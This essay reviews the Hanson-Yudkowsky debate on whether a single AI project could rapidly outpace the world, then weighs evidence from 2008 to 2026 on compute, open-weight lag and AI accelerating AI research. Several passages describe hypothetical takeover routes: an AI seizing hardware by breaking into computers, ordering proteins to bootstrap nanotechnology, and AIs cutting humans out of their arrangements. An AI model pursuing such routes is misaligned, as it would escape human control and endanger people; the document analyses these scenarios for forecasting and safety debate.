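It is easy to underestimate how much longer a small project needs to catch up with the rest of the world if the rest of the world is growing too. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a project starts with a millionth of the ability of everyone else combined. To draw level, it needs about 20 more doublings than everyone else. If it doubles every 1.4 days while everyone else stands still, that takes four weeks. If everyone else doubles every 1.5 days, the project gains one doubling on them only every 21 days, so it needs about 420 days. By then the rest of the world would have doubled 280 times, growing by a factor larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth would have to stop long before that,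 so in practice the project would never catch up.

Hanson thought the AI would need many more than 20 doublings in ability. Measuring ability by economic output, he reasoned that taking over the world requires roughly ten billion times the ability of one person, and that the AI would start far below one person. By his estimate, it would have to double more than 60 times in about a week, or once every 2.8 hours.

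Yudkowsky said this misstated his view. He expected programmers to spend some years bringing the AI to a critical point. The AI would then improve by a factor of between a hundred and a million, and could then develop nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. That is 7 to 20 doublings, which is much easier to achieve. But competitors would have those first years to find out what the project is doing.

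He also thought a small project could gain an advantage by rapidly expanding its AI's hardware. The brains of human ancestors grew about fivefold in five million years, but an AI might spread onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes by renting computers or breaking into them over the internet. He thought one large mind would use this hardware better than many small ones, just as four chimpanzees do not add up to a human. He complained that Hanson's models left out such possibilities because they treated minds as "little black boxes" that resemble people but cost less.

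So a project that started small might not stay small. Yudkowsky added, though, that extra hardware would have this effect only for an AI that was already improving itself, not for one that was "just stupid". Rivals could rent more computers too, so the project would have an advantage only if its software were already much better, which Hanson doubted.

### The exception for brain emulation

Hanson did think brain emulation could bring a sudden gain. An emulation that almost works is not very useful, so its value could jump when the last problems were solved. Developers would also be moving an existing mind, with all its modules, into a machine, so they would not have to invent each module.

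Even so, he did not expect the first successful team to rule the world. In November 2008 he guessed that dozens of groups would try once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. There were few ways to do it, so he found it hard to imagine the leader being much more than a year ahead. The leader would then have to make its emulations cheaper and win over regulators and customers. Selling them might leak its methods, but Hanson thought the leader probably couldn't resist the revenue, which might help it pull ahead. At the extreme, he thought a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did.

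In comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, replied that a team could scan a few experts who shared its aims and run millions of copies of them at high speed. The copies would form a group of unprecedented size and unity, which could improve the technology, lobby governments and buy up hardware. Or a government could scan people chosen for their loyalty, test the copies thoroughly and regularly restore them from old backups to keep their values from drifting.

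Hanson answered that companies would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that even twins fight and ideological movements split. He called Shulman's comments "crazy paranoid rants". His reply did not address the point about backups, or Shulman's argument that a government which understood the stakes would not leave the technology to a company. Shulman's scenario is probably the strongest case in the debate for a lasting lead, because it depends more on copying and loyalty than on a series of brilliant discoveries. But its most likely winner is a powerful state with a large share of the world's computers, rather than a small project.

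### From a lead to control

A project that got ahead would still have to turn its ability into power. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that designs proteins, orders them online from a laboratory that delivers within 72 hours, and uses them to make its first nanotechnology. But he did not think self-replicating machines would be enough by themselves. Their owner would also need weapons or some means of surveillance, which take a lot of design work, so a lead of one week might be far too short.

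Hanson asked why an AI with better ideas would choose war over trade. Large-scale cooperation among people depends on property rights and other institutions that enforce agreements, and he expected AIs to need such institutions to keep the peace among themselves. They would avoid attacking humans because that would endanger those institutions. Rival projects could also agree in advance to share information or buy stakes in one another, so that each would gain something whichever one won.

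Yudkowsky thought the AIs could easily agree to leave slow, defenceless humans out of the arrangement. He also pointed out that it is much easier to argue that no AI will outrun the other AIs than that AIs together will not outrun people. If he was right, humans could lose control to a whole economy of AIs even if Hanson was right about locality and no single project took over.

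## What has AI development since 2008 shown?

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky expected the kind of AI that now leads the field. Today's best systems are neural networks, programs that contain a vast number of values called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, are first trained to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Researchers write the training program, but the network's knowledge comes from the text.

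No such system has gone foom or taken over the world. But Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about where progress in AI comes from and how quickly it spreads, and there is now a good deal of evidence on both.

### Computing power

Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that a mind about as smart as a person could run on a desktop computer of the time, or maybe even one from 1996, if somebody knew how to write it. The next decade would have surprised anyone who believed this. Most people date the rise of neural networks to AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. Its makers used graphics chips to train a much bigger network than before in about a week. From then until 2020, the computing power used in training runs doubled about every six months.

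By one outside guess, training Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic, took around 10^27 arithmetic operations. A 2008 desktop doing 50 billion operations a second would need more than 600 million years to perform that many.

Yudkowsky's guess was about running a mind, though, and a model takes far less computing power to run than to train. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card match the best AI within a year or less. So someone in a basement can run an AI about as good as the best models of a year earlier, but could not have trained those models there.

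Yudkowsky has since argued that the industry uses huge amounts of computing power because its researchers don't understand intelligence well enough to need much less. Steven Byrnes developed a similar idea in 2025, and it is probably the best remaining case for the "brain in a box in a basement". Byrnes does not expect large language models to lead to superintelligence. He points out that humans invented science and spacecraft although nothing in the brain's evolution had prepared it for either. He thinks the brain can do this because of a fairly simple learning method, which nobody has found yet and which would need very little computing power by today's standards. Once a small group got it working, they might need little further research to turn an unimpressive program into a superintelligent one, and the program might not have to improve itself.

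The brain shows that powerful learning can run on about 20 watts, but not that a small team would be the first to find such a method. Large companies are looking for new methods too, and they have more researchers and more computers to test them on. If a small team did find it, the money and hardware that now protect the leading companies would matter much less.

### Insights or accumulated content

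In 2023 a reviewer read about 700 pages of the debate and its follow-ups to see whose predictions had held up better. For each question, the reviewer asked which debater's view would have made later events more surprising.

| Question | Better prediction | Reason given in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc promising? | Yudkowsky | The best AI systems have no use for its hand-coded knowledge |
| Would brain emulation come first? | Yudkowsky, by a little | AI is well on its way and emulation looks as distant as in 2008 |
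| Can AIs share what they have learned? | Hanson | Developers reuse parts of trained networks in other systems |
| Do improvements to one AI help others? | Hanson | Most developers use the same basic design, the transformer |
| Does progress depend on computing power? | Hanson | Nearly all of it since 2012 has needed more |
| Does AI need humanity's stored knowledge? | Unclear, perhaps Hanson | Language models learn from it, but a Go program did without |

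The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better. Weighting the questions differently could give anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson.

Several commenters disagreed, especially about sharing. They pointed out that developers mostly train each new model from scratch, which is closer to what Yudkowsky would have guessed. Developers can merge two language models by averaging their weights, but generally only if the models went through the same early training. Others replied that hobbyists were already improving small models by training them on text written by GPT-4. This kind of imitation is nothing like the trade in thoughts that Yudkowsky had considered, but Hanson's argument depends only on rivals catching up.

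Another commenter thought neural networks should have surprised Hanson. Hanson had admired Cyc because he expected an AI to need much separate work for each skill, whereas a language model acquires many skills from one training process. A more awkward complaint was that a prediction may never have been definite enough to score if people still can't agree on how it turned out.

Yudkowsky thinks AI development since 2008 has supported his view more than Hanson's. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero, which reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that centuries of accumulated human knowledge are a weak barrier to a good learning system. He wrote that, on the scale between Hanson and himself, "reality held a more extreme position than I did". Hanson replied that his view had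 always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly, and that a Go program is a narrow tool. Yudkowsky later added that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had a simpler design and more general abilities than even he had argued for. The 2023 reviewer searched the debate for a clear prediction of this sort and could not find one.

Language models fit neither man's picture well. They have a fairly simple, general design, as Yudkowsky would have liked, but they get much of their ability from what people have written, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel paid for an experiment in which he and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 to see which explained more of the improvement in the first stage of training. Patel (2026) reports in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that the data explained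 more.

The data behind that apparent win for content had improved mostly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text, which people who know only machine learning can do. Lenat's team, by contrast, typed in millions of facts. Developers can also keep their methods to themselves, whereas Hanson had expected everybody to share content. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable models that anyone can download, and none came with the full recipe for its training data.

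### How far behind are the followers?

The best available measure of information leaks is how far "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind models with private weights. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available model with private weights first matched each major open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

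The lag has not changed much in two years. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and China's DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute got a similar result in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that recent open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

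So far this is much closer to what Hanson expected than to a lone project leaving everyone behind. But this doesn't show that small groups can keep up, because the companies making the best open models are also large. Raschka also notes that private labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. If a company kept its best model for its own research, outsiders would underestimate its lead and couldn't train their own models on its answers.

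A lag of a few months also matters more when progress is faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, found that models' "time horizons" were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. At that doubling rate, a leader three months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the follower can.

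If AI ability doubled every month, the slower of the two rates in Hanson's forecast for a future economy, a three-month lag would mean an eightfold difference in ability. If it doubled every week, Hanson's faster rate, the difference would be about 8,000-fold. If it doubled every 1.5 days, as in the earlier example of a project chasing the rest of the world, three months would contain 60 doublings, and the leader would be ahead by a factor of more than a billion billion.

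Hanson could answer that copying would speed up too. Some of it surely would, since AI could help followers work out what the leader had done. But a follower must also obtain chips and train a model, and it can't start copying an advance it hasn't heard of. If the world economy doubled every week, the lag would have to shrink from months to days for a lead to stay small.

Anthropic has already tried to limit what its rivals can learn. In 2026 it let METR examine internal data on how much AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

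### AI that speeds up AI research

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people, and concluded that the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Anthropic's combined index of test scores has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but was very unsure of this.

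*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the work of each researcher. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the software uses that power. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total pace. Software research also needs computers for experiments. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of software improvement without more experiments takes nine times as much labour.

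Cotra estimates the necessary increase at four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now because the easier discoveries have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. They also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

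This is a kind of recursive self-improvement, since AI is helping to make better AI. But it happens inside a large company, through researchers, data centres and repeated training runs, whereas Yudkowsky had imagined a program redesigning its own code. He also predicted a curve that was either flat or "FOOM", and thought AI would pass through the middle ground very quickly, if at all. A doubled pace falls in that middle ground, and it is hard to tell whether AI will stay there.

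Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. For an explosion, the whole loop must keep speeding up even when computing power is fixed. Davidson thinks METR's findings show that the first link is much stronger than he had believed. The second is less certain, because a shortage of computers for experiments could still slow progress later, although a doubled pace rules out the most pessimistic views about that shortage. Davidson became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

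It is also unclear how much of the acceleration is specific to Anthropic. When METR included models from all developers, the rate was only 1.4 times the earlier one. If the difference is real, Anthropic's yearly lead over the average developer grows by at least half a year of progress at the earlier rate, which would favour Yudkowsky. But METR suggested two possible explanations that don't require Anthropic to be pulling ahead. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

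Not all acceleration comes from AI improving itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Many developers now make such models, so the new method has spread through the industry, much as Hanson would have expected.

Google DeepMind's own data, unlike Anthropic's, showed no significant speed-up in its AI progress, Decrypt reported in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. He may have been describing newer work, or using the phrase for any help that AI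 gives in building its successors. Either way, his interview is weaker evidence than the October measurements.

Test results may also exaggerate what AI can do in everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's tests with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI measured in its real work and 41 times what Google measured, and the gap was growing. One likely reason is that models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, while much of research consists of deciding which question to work on. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful.

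### Forecasts in late 2026

Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. He responds to the problem of judgment by arguing that AI research can be checked unusually well. For example, a researcher can measure how accurately a model predicts text that wasn't in its training data, or how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game. Patel therefore thinks AI could become very good at AI research while remaining worse than people at most jobs. Such a system might then make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and its successors would be good at nearly everything.

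Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a more alarming forecast in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress and could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that he wants developers to pause. Christiano had argued against Yudkowsky for years that AI would advance smoothly, without one sudden leap. His forecast shows that someone can fear an early takeover without expecting a small project to surprise the world. Cotra similarly calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the present acceleration compounds. Both forecasts depend heavily on feedback that has been visible for only about a year, in a company that has withheld much of the evidence.

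Hanson has conceded something about content but little about locality. By 2011 he allowed that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format. In 2019 he told the research group AI Impacts that citations in machine learning are spread across papers much as they are in other fields, which suggested to him that the field's advances don't come in unusually large lumps. When he debated the podcaster Liron Shapira in 2024, he still argued from the long history of economic growth and thought it implausible that a runaway AI would soon wipe out humanity. He made these arguments before METR found that AI was speeding up research at a leading company.
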